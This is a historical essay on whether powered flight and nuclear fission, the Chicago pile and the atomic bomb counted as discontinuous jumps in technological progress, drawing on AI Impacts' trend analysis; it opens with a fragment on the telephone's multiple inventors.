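The number of inventors depends on what counts as a telephone. If a telephone is an instrument that sends musical notes by wire, Reis had one by 1861. If it is a plan for sending speech with a continuously varying current, Bell and Gray filed theirs on the same day. Bell has the best claim to transmitting the first clear sentence. But calling someone across town also required a strong transmitter and a switchboard, and Bell depended on other inventors for both.

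## Powered flight from Cayley to the Wright brothers and after

Unlike the telephone, the aeroplane can be compared with an earlier trend. By 1903 people had been riding in gliders for half a century and flying self-propelled models for more than thirty years, and they had measured the distances of many of these flights. We can check which of the earlier records the Wright brothers broke.

### What each forerunner supplied

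For centuries, would-be fliers copied birds, whose flapping wings both hold them up and drive them forward. In 1799 George Cayley, an English landowner, arrived at a design that separated these functions, with a fixed wing for lift, another device for propulsion, and a tail for stability. He launched a model glider of this kind in 1804. *The Achievement of Flight*, a chapter in a history of NASA's work on aerodynamics, credits the model with essentially all the elements of a modern aeroplane. In 1853 one of his full-size gliders carried his coachman across a small valley, perhaps as far as 500 yards.

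Cayley had no suitable engine. In 1809 he estimated that an especially light steam engine would weigh 163 pounds per horsepower, including an hour's coal and water. He suggested that exploding gas under a piston might work instead.

While engines remained too heavy, others worked on wings and balance. In 1871 Francis Wenham and John Browning demonstrated an enclosed wind tunnel, as Massinari recounts in *Experimental and Computational Aerodynamics of Lilienthal's Rundlaufapparat* (2025). A wind tunnel is a duct that blows air past a fixed model, so that an experimenter can measure the forces on a wing without flying it. That same year Alphonse Pénaud's model, driven by a twisted rubber band, flew 131 feet across a Paris garden. He had angled its tail and bent up its wing tips so that it would right itself without a pilot after a disturbance.

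Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, measured the lift of curved wings on a whirling arm and published tables of the results in 1889. From 1891 he made about 2,000 glides. The longest covered about 250 metres (820 feet) according to Massinari, or over 1,000 feet according to *The Achievement of Flight*. He steered by swinging his legs and body. In August 1896 a gust pushed up the nose of his glider until the wings lost their lift. He could not shift his weight fast enough to recover, crashed, and died the next day.

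Octave Chanute, an American civil engineer, surveyed other people's work on flight in 27 magazine instalments, republished them as the book *Progress in Flying Machines* in 1894, and exchanged letters with dozens of experimenters. In 1896 he and a younger engineer, Augustus Herring, built a biplane glider braced much like a bridge, with upright struts and crossed wires. The Wrights' first glider had a similar structure.

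Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, showed that a heavier-than-air machine could fly a long way under its own power. On 6 May 1896 his unpiloted, thirty-pound steam-driven model flew 4,200 feet over the Potomac River. Another of his models flew more than 5,000 feet that November.

Langley then enlarged the design to carry a man, wrongly assuming that what worked for a model would work at full size. Doubling every dimension of a machine quadruples its wing area but multiplies its weight by eight, so the same structure becomes much weaker for its load. The full-size machine crashed into the river on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December, when its rear wings folded during the launch.

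By then, car and motorcycle makers had created the light petrol engine that Cayley lacked. In 1894, Hiram Maxim had briefly lifted a four-ton steam-driven aeroplane a few inches off its track. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Five Smart Men Who Didn't Invent the Airplane*, he concluded that a practical machine would have to wait for a better internal-combustion engine. The Wrights' 1903 engine weighed about 200 pounds and produced 12½ horsepower, or about 16 pounds per horsepower.

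The engine was necessary, but it doesn't explain why the Wrights succeeded and Langley failed. Langley's assistant Charles Manly had built him a 52-horsepower engine. *Sorry, but no, the Wright brothers did not really invent the airplane*, an article from Ingenium, Canada's national science museums, rates Manly's engine far above the Wrights' in both power and power-to-weight ratio.

### Control in three directions

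An aircraft can turn about three axes. It can roll (one wing drops and the other rises), pitch (the nose moves up or down) and yaw (the nose swings left or right). After Lilienthal's death, Chanute and Langley looked for a machine so stable that the pilot would have little to do. The Wrights, who made bicycles, thought an aeroplane could be as unstable as a bicycle if the pilot had good controls and enough practice.

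The Wrights' 1899 kite had cords that twisted the wings, so that one side lifted more than the other and the kite rolled. Their 1900 glider added an elevator, a small horizontal surface in front of the wings, to control pitch. Yaw was harder to control. The side of the wing with more lift also had more drag, which swung the nose the wrong way. They added a fixed vertical tail to their 1902 glider to prevent this, but then a glider that slipped sideways could spiral into the sand, as Hackaday describes. They solved this by making the tail a movable rudder and connecting it to the wing-twisting cables.

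They practised on this glider before they fitted an engine to any machine. Their patent covered the control system rather than the powered machine. According to Invention & Technology's *How The Airplane Learned To Fly*, their lawyer advised this because the Patent Office would otherwise have wanted a working model of a flying machine.

The brothers expected to adapt a ship's propeller but decided to design their own by calculation. They treated a propeller as a wing that moves in a circle, and chose its shape from their measurements of wings. According to Hackaday, they estimated that it turned 66% of the engine's power into thrust, and modern tests put the figure at 75%. The propeller allowed them to fly with an engine less than a quarter as powerful as Langley's.

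### Why the first gliders lifted too little

The Wrights' gliders of 1900 and 1901 were disappointing. NASA reports that they had designed the 1901 machine to lift 250 pounds, including a pilot, in a 15-mile-an-hour wind. It could barely lift its own 100 pounds. They had used the standard equation of the time:

Lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

Lift is in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles an hour. The constant k is the force of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a square foot of flat plate facing it. Engineers called it Smeaton's coefficient, after John Smeaton, who had surveyed the Newcomen engines around Newcastle. The lift coefficient is the ratio of a wing's lift to the force on a flat plate of equal area facing the same wind. It depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and Lilienthal's tables listed it for his wings.

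Chanute worked through an example for one of Lilienthal's glides in a 1901 letter, *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*. The glider had 151 square feet of wing, flew at 20.13 miles an hour and had a lift coefficient of 0.79. Chanute used a k of 0.005. The result changes a great deal with other values:

| Value of k | Source of the value | Predicted lift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0054 | The most popular value, according to Hackaday | 261 lb |
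| 0.005 | Chanute, and the Wrights at first | 242 lb |
| 0.0033 | The Wrights from autumn 1901 | 160 lb |

Lowering the constant from 0.0054 to 0.0033 cuts the predicted lift by 39%. The Wrights gave their starting value as 0.005 in their letters, so the cut for their gliders was 34%. Lilienthal and his glider together weighed 220 pounds, so with the lower constant he would have needed a speed of nearly 24 miles an hour to stay up. Someone may have misjudged the speed, or the air may have been less still than the report said.

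The modern value of k is about 0.00326, very close to the Wrights'. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission is wrong to say that the older figure went unquestioned for almost 150 years. Cayley's measurements of 1809 imply a k of 0.0039. When Wilbur looked up other people's experiments, he found that Langley, the U.S. Weather Bureau and the English meteorologist William Dines had all obtained about two-thirds of Smeaton's value.

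The error in the constant k explains only part of the missing lift. According to NASA's *1901 bicycle tests*, the 1901 glider produced a third of the lift its designers expected. Correcting k lowers the expected lift only to two-thirds of the original figure, so a further error accounted for the remaining factor of about two.

Wilbur first blamed Lilienthal's table. The brothers mounted a curved surface and a smaller flat plate on a bicycle wheel and rode it through calm air to find the angle at which the two would balance. Lilienthal's table implied that the curved surface would balance the plate at 5° to the wind, but it needed 18°. On 6 October 1901, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur wrote that he was "absolutely certain" that the table was seriously wrong.

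The brothers then made better instruments and put them in a trough with a fan, which they soon developed into a six-foot wind tunnel. Each wing pulled against a flat plate in the same wind, so neither k nor the exact wind speed affected the result. By 16 October, in a second letter also titled *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur had decided that Lilienthal was "very much nearer the truth" than the brothers had thought.

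The tables were fairly accurate for Lilienthal's wings, but the Wrights had applied them to wings of a different shape. Their 1900 glider's wings had a much shallower curve than those in the tables. The 1901 wings had a deeper curve, but its shape was still different, and according to the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company the wings were also too wide from front to back for their length, which reduces lift. NASA agrees that the shapes did not match but describes Lilienthal's wings as the short ones. That is hard to reconcile with the test wing in Massinari's reconstruction, which is 1.8 metres long and 0.4 metres wide.

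Lilienthal had also made two sets of measurements, one in natural wind and one in still air, and the natural-wind figures were about 50% higher. The Wrights' early tunnel results were close to the still-air figures. Wilbur suspected that they had designed their gliders from the natural-wind figures. If so, switching to the still-air figures would reduce the expected lift by another third. Correcting both the figures and the constant would bring the prediction down to 44% of the original, leaving a much smaller error due to wing shape.

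Whether Smeaton's constant caused the error in the Wrights' lift calculations depends on how Lilienthal got his coefficients. He divided the force he measured on a wing by the force on a flat plate. If he calculated the plate's force with Smeaton's constant instead of measuring it, his coefficients were too low, but anyone who multiplied them by the same constant would get the correct lift because the two errors would cancel. Massinari notes that historians still disagree about which he did. The close match between his still-air figures and the Wrights' wind-tunnel results suggests that he measured the force on a real plate, in which case the constant did cause the error.

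The brothers tested a wide range of miniature wings that autumn and found that long, narrow ones with a flatter curve worked best. The 1902 glider had wings of this kind, and it flew well.

### From 120 feet to 24 miles

On 17 December 1903 the Wrights made four powered flights from a level rail. Orville's first covered 120 feet in twelve seconds, and Wilbur's last covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. A gust then wrecked the machine.

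| Date | Machine | Pilot on board | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | Pénaud, rubber-driven model | No | 131 feet |
| 1890 | Clément Ader, steam aeroplane | Yes | Perhaps 165 feet |
| 1891–96 | Lilienthal, gliders | Yes | 820 to just over 1,000 feet |
| May 1896 | Langley, steam model | No | 4,200 feet |
| December 1903 | Wrights, first and fourth flights | Yes | 120 and 852 feet |
| August 1904 | Wrights | Yes | 1,304 feet |
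| 29 September 1905 | Wrights | Yes | 12 miles |
| 5 October 1905 | Wrights | Yes | 24 miles |
| December 1908 | Wrights, in France | Yes | 77 miles |

In 1904 the Wrights moved their test flights to Huffman Prairie, a pasture near their home in Dayton. It was less than half a mile across in any direction, so they could not fly far without turning. Wilbur flew the first full circle on 20 September 1904. The brothers made 105 flights that year but spent only 45 minutes in the air in total.

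Sometimes the machine would not level out after a tight turn and slid into the ground. On 28 September 1905, Orville was sliding towards a thorn tree when he pushed the nose down to land, and to his surprise the wings began to level. The inner wing had been moving too slowly in the turn to carry its share of the load, and diving gave it more speed. Using this technique, the brothers could circle for as long as the engine would run. Wilbur flew 12 miles the next day and 24 miles on 5 October.

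Reliable recovery from turns was a threshold: once pilots could do it, they no longer had to land after a few laps, even though the wings and engine did not suddenly get much better in the last week of September.

The Wrights then stopped flying for more than two years. According to American Heritage's *A Machine of Practical Utility* (2024), they feared that rivals would copy what they saw. They resumed in the spring of 1908, by which time they had a patent and sales contracts. That August, Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans and amazed the French, many of whom had doubted the brothers' claims. In July 1909 Louis Blériot flew a French monoplane across the English Channel, a little over twenty miles.

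The U.S. Army bought a Wright machine in 1909, but aeroplanes earned little money for years. The economist Peter Meyer writes in *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* (2025) that around 1911 military and postal contracts were small and there were hardly any passengers. The First World War brought large military orders. The first airlines started soon after the war with converted bombers, as *Open Source Philosophy and the Dawn of Aviation* (2012) recounts, and the Junkers F.13, designed for passengers, flew in 1919.

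### What jumped in 1903

The flights of December 1903 set no record for distance. Langley's model had flown about five times as far in 1896, and Lilienthal had glided about as far with no engine. The ground distance understates what the Wrights did, because they flew into a strong wind. In his telegram home, Orville gave an airspeed of 31 miles an hour against a 21-mile-an-hour wind, so in 59 seconds the machine moved about half a mile through the air, which is still less than Langley's model flew.

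The aeroplane was not fast either, since trains had gone faster for decades. Piloted flights did last longer. *The Achievement of Flight* gives 15 seconds for Lilienthal's longest glide, while a glide of 250 metres at the speed in Chanute's example would have taken about 28 seconds. Wilbur's 59-second flight was therefore two to four times as long.

The real break came when a piloted machine first stayed in the air under its own power and under control. As with any first, we can't measure this jump in years of progress.

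Flight distance did jump in 1905. Pénaud's model flew 131 feet in 1871 and Langley's flew 4,200 feet in 1896, so the record for self-propelled machines had doubled about every five years. At that rate, it would have reached about 12,000 feet by December 1903, far more than the Wrights managed then, and about three miles by October 1905. Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles that month, which was three doublings above the trend, or about 15 years ahead of it. If we assume linear growth through the same two points instead, his flight was more than 700 years ahead.

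Neither figure is very reliable, because the trend is based on two models with different kinds of engine. But by both figures, the first flight was below the trend and the jump came almost two years later. After 1905 the Wrights' own progress was much slower. Their best distance had doubled every three months between the end of 1903 and October 1905, but then took three years to triple. They didn't fly for most of those years, so the slowdown is weak evidence of what the machine could have done. These calculations follow AI Impacts' method for sizing jumps. AI Impacts found a jump in aviation at the first non-stop Atlantic crossing in 1919.

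Powered flight surprised anyone who was not following the details. In the autumn of 1903, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in print that the materials and knowledge of the day did not really allow it. But the Wrights had known since 1902 that they could control a glider, and had calculated how much power they needed.

### Rival claims to the first flight

Several other people are said to have flown before the Wrights, or to deserve the credit for other reasons. Clément Ader, a French engineer, has a good claim to have left the ground first. In 1890 his bat-winged steam aeroplane made a powered hop of perhaps 165 feet, about a foot off the ground. It had no tail and no way to control roll. Ader still had not found a way to fly by 1897, when his third machine failed to take off.

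The claim that Gustave Whitehead, a German-born mechanic in Connecticut, flew before the Wrights is doubtful. A local newspaper reported that he flew half a mile in August 1901, more than two years before their first powered flight. But no clear photograph shows him in the air, most of the supporting testimony dates from decades later, and he never repeated the flight in a public test. If he could fly half a mile in 1901, it is hard to see why he didn't demonstrate it a few years later, when many people were offering prizes and money for such a flight.

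Richard Pearse, a New Zealand farmer, built an ingenious monoplane, and neighbours later remembered seeing it leave the ground in 1902 or 1903. Pearse himself said he began serious work later than that, and he credited the Wrights with the first successful powered flights. His statements are better evidence of the date than his neighbours' memories.

The German civil servant Karl Jatho's claim to have made a hop of about 60 feet in August 1903 has a similar problem. Ingenium reports that nobody has found a newspaper article from the time and that the work on his notebooks really began in 1933.

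Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian in Paris, made undisputed public flights of up to about 720 feet in the autumn of 1906. His supporters argue that he made the first proper flight because he took off on wheels in front of official observers, while the Wrights flew in near secrecy from a rail and later used a catapult. But the Wrights did not use the catapult until September 1904. In December 1903 they took off from level ground with engine power alone, although a strong headwind helped them. By the time Santos-Dumont flew, Wilbur had flown 24 miles in circles in front of a crowd that included a reporter.

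The Smithsonian promoted Langley for years. In 1914 the aircraft maker Glenn Curtiss, whom the Wrights were suing over their patent, rebuilt Langley's wrecked machine and made short flights in it. He had secretly made extensive changes, including to the engine and propellers, so his flights can't show that the original would have worked in 1903.

### Open exchange among experimenters

*The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* (Meyer, 2013) argues that experimenters invented the aeroplane much as programmers now write open-source software. Meyer describes them sharing their work through journals, clubs, letters and visits, and treating the hundreds of aeronautical patents from before 1900 as publications rather than property. Santos-Dumont and the Australian kite experimenter Lawrence Hargrave refused on principle to patent their aircraft. Meyer finds few licences or lawsuits from before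 1908.

The early experimenters in flight had nothing to sell, unlike the Cornish engineers who published their engines' duty, who had mines to pump and reputations to advertise. In *Network of Tinkerers*, Meyer models the flight experimenters as people who care about solving the problem and hardly at all about profit. Such people gain by sharing, since someone else's result may bring a solution closer. His theory also predicts that the sharing will stop once a solution looks profitable, which is more or less what happened.

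Aeronautical patents grew by 5% to 7% a year until about 1905 and then more than quadrupled between 1907 and 1910. Companies owned at most about a tenth of them before the First World War and about a quarter during it. Meyer describes his data as preliminary. He counts an invention again each time its owner filed in another country, so the number of new inventions probably rose less steeply than the number of patents.

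The Wrights were only partly open about their work. In a November 1900 letter, also titled *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur offered to tell Chanute anything he wanted to know but asked him not to publish details of the glider's construction or operation. Chanute still told others a good deal. When he introduced Wilbur's 1901 lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, he told the audience that the brothers had attempted things he and Lilienthal had not dared to try.

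After 1909 the Wrights sued aviators who flew in the United States without a patent licence. Ingenium says these suits seriously held back American aviation until 1917, when the government approved a pool in which manufacturers shared patents. Meyer can't yet tell from his data whether the lawsuits changed how much people invented.

### Whether someone else would have flown

Some of the Wrights' steps were true multiples. Edson Gallaudet, a physics instructor at Yale, had flown kites with twisting wings before the Wrights did, and they didn't know about his work. Other people had also measured a lower value for the air-pressure constant. But nobody is known to have achieved controlled, powered flight independently at about the same time.

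Those who came next did not work independently. Ferdinand Ferber, a French army captain, began with gliders inspired by Lilienthal, then based his next design on what Chanute told him about the Wrights. He exchanged letters with the brothers and put an engine on his glider in 1903, but it still could not take off in 1905. His experience also shows that hearing about the Wrights' gliders was not enough to copy them quickly.

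Meyer's patent data are only weak evidence that the field was moving towards fixed wings independently of the Wrights. Before 1900, more than half of aeronautical patents were for balloons and other lighter-than-air craft. The shift towards fixed wings was sharpest between 1903 and 1905, before most people knew that the Wrights had flown. But news of their gliders was already spreading, and Meyer takes the shift as a sign that inventors were well informed, so it doesn't show what they would have done without that news.

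The dates of the first European flights give a minimum for the delay. Santos-Dumont flew almost three years after the Wrights' first flights. His machine, which had wings made of Hargrave's box kites, owed little to the Wrights. Henri Farman flew Europe's first officially observed one-kilometre circuit in January 1908, more than three years after Wilbur's first circle.

Without the Wrights, someone would probably have made a straight powered flight by 1906 or soon after. Léon Levavasseur's light Antoinette engines were on sale in France by then, and a strong enough engine can make up for poor wings and propellers. Control would have taken longer, since most builders were seeking stability instead. But anyone who could stay up for a minute would soon have needed to turn, and would have had many more chances to learn than Lilienthal did in his short glides. A delay of about five years seems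 likely, and ten would not be surprising.

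## Nuclear fission, the first pile and the atomic bomb

Rival nuclear physics laboratories in the 1930s often reached the same result within weeks of each other, whereas nobody is known to have matched the Wrights independently. The physicists' work led to a bomb thousands of times as powerful as any earlier explosive of the same weight. It also led to the nuclear reactor, whose builders measured how close they were to success and predicted when they would reach it.

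### From Szilard's idea to fission

The nucleus of an atom contains protons, which carry an electric charge, and neutrons, which carry none. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in England in 1932. Because a nucleus does not repel neutrons, physicists could use them to bombard even the heaviest atoms. In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, realised that if an element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction could spread from atom to atom. He patented this idea of a chain reaction, but he did not know which element would sustain one.

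In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium, the heaviest element then known, and found several new radioactive substances. Fermi thought he had made elements heavier than uranium. That September the German chemist Ida Noddack pointed out that the nucleus might instead have broken into several large pieces. She was right, and researchers in Rome, Paris and Berlin read her article, but none followed it up. She had no experiment or theory to support the idea, and every nuclear reaction then known chipped off only small particles.

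In Berlin, Otto Hahn, Lise Meitner and Fritz Strassmann spent four years trying to identify the new substances. Irène Curie and Pavel Savitch, in Paris, found one that behaved like lanthanum, an element much lighter than uranium. It was lanthanum, but they did not conclude that the uranium had split. Hahn dismissed their result as contamination. Strassmann was less sure and repeated the work.

Hahn and Strassmann thought they had found radium, which is chemically similar to barium. They had added barium to carry the substance out of solution, but then could not separate the two, although known radium separated easily in the same test. In December 1938 they concluded that the substance was barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. They published the evidence in *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation* (1939).

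Meitner, who was of Jewish descent, had fled to Sweden that summer. She and her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, worked out what had happened. In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (1939), they compared the nucleus to a drop of liquid. Something like surface tension holds the drop together, while the protons' electric charge pushes it apart. They estimated that the two effects would cancel at about 100 protons. Uranium has 92, so a single extra neutron could be enough to split it.

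Meitner and Frisch calculated that the two halves would fly apart with about 200 million electronvolts of energy, tens of millions of times as much as a carbon atom releases when it burns. They named the process "fission". Frisch detected the fast-moving fragments in January 1939 and described the experiment in *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment* (1939).

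Other researchers came close to discovering fission, but none is known to have discovered it independently. Since Curie and Savitch already had lanthanum in their samples, someone would probably have recognised fission within a year or two without Hahn and Strassmann. But having the evidence did not guarantee quick recognition, since Fermi had also split uranium in 1934 and nobody realised it for more than four years.

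### Duplicate results before and after fission

Laboratories raced each other in much of the physics surrounding fission. In 1918 Hahn and Meitner found a long-lived form of protactinium, and Frederick Soddy and John Cranston announced the same discovery a few months later. In October 1934 Meitner reported that nuclei capture slow neutrons more readily than fast ones. Within days Fermi reached the same conclusion by a different route, after noticing that uranium became more radioactive on a wooden table than on a marble one. Hydrogen in the wood had slowed the neutrons.

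Once physicists knew about fission, they needed to find out whether it released enough neutrons for Szilard's chain reaction. Hans von Halban, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Lew Kowarski found evidence in Paris that it did. At Columbia University in New York, Fermi, Herbert Anderson and H. B. Hanstein estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. They dated their paper eight days after the French submitted theirs, according to *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a survey of early reactor experiments. Szilard, who had moved to New York, made a separate measurement with Walter Zinn. Their paper, *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons* (1939), appeared in April.

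All three groups had heard the same news and asked the obvious next question, so these measurements are good evidence that any one group was replaceable after the discovery of fission, but not that Hahn and Strassmann were replaceable in making that discovery.

Szilard feared that Germany would build a bomb. According to EBSCO's *Fermi Creates the First Controlled Nuclear Fission Chain Reaction*, he persuaded American colleagues, including Fermi, to delay publishing their results. The Paris group published anyway, and the Columbia papers followed.

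### The multiplication factor

The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation of a chain reaction for each neutron in the generation before. Suppose a source puts 100 neutrons into some uranium and k is 0.9. They produce 90 more, which produce 81, and so on until the chain dies out. The total for each neutron from the source is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

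| k | Total neutrons per source neutron |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | No limit |

Raising k from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the output by ten, and raising it to 0.999 does so again. At 1 the reaction "goes critical", meaning it sustains itself without a source. Above 1 it grows until something stops it. A steady rise in k can therefore produce a sudden change in output, which is why Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later used the first reactor as an analogy for AI.

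It was hard to reach a k of 1 with natural uranium. Only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the type that slow neutrons split easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to capture fast neutrons without splitting. But Reed explains that with slow neutrons, uranium-235 is over 200 times as likely to split as uranium-238 is to capture the neutron. That more than makes up for uranium-238 being about 140 times as common.

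A reactor therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many, but graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, both work. Fermi and Szilard decided to place lumps of uranium at regular intervals in a stack of graphite, which they called a pile. Many neutrons would then slow down in the graphite before they reached any uranium-238. The Paris group had also found that fewer neutrons were lost when the uranium was separated from the moderator.

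### Test piles and purer materials

Fermi's team could measure k without building a full-size reactor. They put a neutron source under a column of graphite and uranium and measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell with height. Some neutrons leak out through the sides, and the team could calculate how many. As *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008) explains, the number falls faster than it would from leakage alone if k is below 1, and more slowly if k is above 1.

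The team built 29 of these test piles, mostly in 1942, when they moved from Columbia to the University of Chicago. Reed gives the results, which show what k would be in a pile so large that no neutrons escaped:

| Date in 1942 | Main change | k |
|---|---|---|
| March | First test pile, with uranium oxide in iron cans | 0.87 |
| March–April | Pressed and heated lumps of oxide, without cans | 0.918 |
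| July | Very pure oxide | Just above 1 |
| Summer | A different uranium oxide | 1.014 |
| October | Some layers of uranium metal | 1.035 |
| November | Heavier lumps of metal | 1.039 |

Most of these gains came from removing neutron absorbers such as the iron cans, moisture and impurities. Fermi thought that obtaining large amounts of such pure graphite and uranium was probably the project's greatest difficulty.

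German scientists had failed to overcome this difficulty. In January 1941 Walther Bothe concluded from measurements in Heidelberg that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and the Germans turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Reed attributes Bothe's result to experimental error. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) attributes it to impurities and says the graphite was the purest available in Germany, so Bothe's material may have been unsuitable. Fermi and Szilard had found in 1940 that graphite would work, but they did not publish the result.

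Reed counts about 90 piles in six countries between 1939 and the end of 1946, including tests of graphite without uranium. About 60 were American and 20 German, but none of the German piles went critical. In Canada, George Laurence and Weldon Sargent built a graphite pile that reached a k of about 0.9. The first critical pile outside the United States started in Canada in September 1945, with help from veterans of the Paris group. The Soviet Union's first followed in December 1946 and used an American design that spies had obtained. Many laboratories could study fission with a small neutron source and some uranium, but few could obtain hundreds of tons of exceptionally pure material, so far fewer groups independently invented the reactor than discovered the physics behind it.

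### The Chicago pile

Fermi's team began building Chicago Pile-1 in a squash court under the university's sports stands on 16 November 1942. It eventually contained about 385 tons of graphite, 40 tons of uranium oxide and 6 tons of uranium metal, with the best materials near the centre. Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons strongly, suppressed the reaction.

A pile of finite size loses neutrons through its surface. As the pile grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, so a smaller share of them escapes and its effective k rises. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), Fermi's report on the pile, describes how the team determined when the effective k would reach 1.

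Every night they removed the cadmium and left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The uranium itself emitted enough neutrons to serve as a source. If the lattice's k, ignoring neutron leakage, were exactly 1, the foil's activity, A, would rise in proportion to the square of the pile's effective radius, R, so R² ÷ A would stay constant. If k were higher, the ratio would fall as the pile grew and reach zero when the pile went critical.

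| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | R² ÷ A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The foil activity nearly tripled between layers 51 and 54, so a plot of it alone would have risen steeply. But R² ÷ A fell steadily, and a straight line through its last two values reaches zero just before layer 56, where Fermi expected the pile to go critical. The team added a 57th layer on the night of 1 December.

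The test piles had given a slightly less accurate forecast. Fermi calculated that they had underestimated k by about 0.003 or 0.004. He had planned a larger, roughly spherical pile, but the completed part went critical before the sphere was finished.

On the afternoon of 2 December, George Weil pulled out the last cadmium strip in stages. Atomic Archive's *Time Out for Lunch* describes the neutron counts rising after each move and then levelling off, as expected while k is below 1. After Weil made the final move, Fermi told the physicist Arthur Compton that this time the trace would keep climbing. It did, and at 3:36 p.m. the pile went critical. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, and its power reached about half a watt.

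With all the cadmium out, the pile's effective k was about 1.0006. At that value, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations. Most neutrons from fission appear almost at once, and in a graphite pile a generation of them lasts roughly a thousandth of a second. If all the neutrons had appeared that quickly, the power would have doubled in little more than a second.

The Chicago pile's power doubled about once a minute. Around 0.65% of the neutrons come from the radioactive decay of fission fragments, seconds or even a minute after the fission. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) notes that these decays are slow enough to let operators control a reactor. The factor k is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. As long as k exceeds 1 by less than the delayed neutrons' share, the chain reaction can't grow until those neutrons arrive. The pile's excess was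 about a tenth of that limit. Fermi found that with one of the control strips a centimetre from its critical position, the power took about four hours to change substantially.

Going critical was a threshold, but it did not suddenly supply useful energy. The team ran the pile at 200 watts on 12 December and went no higher because of the radiation outside the building. They then rebuilt it outside the city with concrete shielding, and by May 1943 had run it briefly at 140 kilowatts. A larger pile at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, reached 500 kilowatts within a week of starting that November and 4 megawatts by the following July. The production piles at Hanford, in Washington State, ran at 250 megawatts, 500 million times the power of the first test.

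The chain reaction did not surprise the people in charge. In December 1941 Compton had set a target of October 1942 for the chain reaction and October 1943 for a pilot plant. Both came one or two months late. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, records that the US Army had bought land at Oak Ridge and committed millions of dollars before the Chicago pile worked.

### The bomb's power and cost

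A bomb needs a chain reaction that grows on fast neutrons alone, without relying on the delayed ones. Each doubling then takes about 10 billionths of a second. In less than a millionth of a second, eighty doublings turn one fission into about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

Natural uranium can't sustain the explosive chain reaction a bomb needs. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima used uranium rich in uranium-235, which engineers had separated from uranium-238 with enormous effort. The Nagasaki bomb, Fat Man, used plutonium, an element that forms in a reactor when uranium-238 captures neutrons. A bomb also needs a critical mass of either material, below which too many neutrons escape for the reaction to grow.

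An explosive's relative effectiveness factor is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the factor for the best explosives rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, which is two doublings. Fat Man reached about 4,500. At that rate, the roughly eleven doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years.

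AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years. The figure depends on sparse records of early explosives, but it stays above 3,000 years if the trend is linear or if early gunpowder is left out. The comparison slightly understates the bomb's lead because it counts the whole weight of the bomb but only the weight of the explosive material in conventional weapons.

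Cost gives a very different result. AI Impacts estimated the price of the same explosive energy in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| US weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

The early bombs were no cheaper than TNT by this measure, and were about ten times as expensive if we include development costs. This evidence is weak because the figure for one more bomb comes from an anecdote about Fat Man's price, and the 1920 prices leave out the casings and other parts of conventional bombs. AI Impacts also had no long record of prices, so it could not express a jump as years of progress at the earlier rate. The later price suggests that nuclear explosives eventually became much cheaper, although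 some of the weapons in the 2013 plan may have been refurbished.

In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, AI Impacts argues that energy per dollar may be the better measure if the aim was to blow things up cheaply. But explosives also have to be delivered, and AI Impacts' cost figures leave out the aircraft, fuel and crews. A B-29, the type of bomber that dropped Fat Man, could carry about nine tonnes, so matching Fat Man's energy with TNT would have taken more than 2,000 flights. Including delivery costs might therefore show a jump in cost-effectiveness that production costs alone do not.

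### New physics, wartime money and secrecy

The best argument that the bomb was a genuine jump is based on energy per mass. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace points out that nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with almost nothing in between. By her figures, complete fission of a kilogram of uranium would release about 17 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Fat Man released only a small fraction of that energy per kilogram, but still far more than any chemical explosive.

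A large energy gap doesn't by itself rule out a gradual start. Grace cites jet-powered cars, which had a much higher potential speed than earlier cars but at first broke records only by a little. The first nuclear weapons could have been barely better than TNT if designers had been able to release only a tiny part of the available energy. She argues that critical mass prevented this, since a device with too little material doesn't explode at all.

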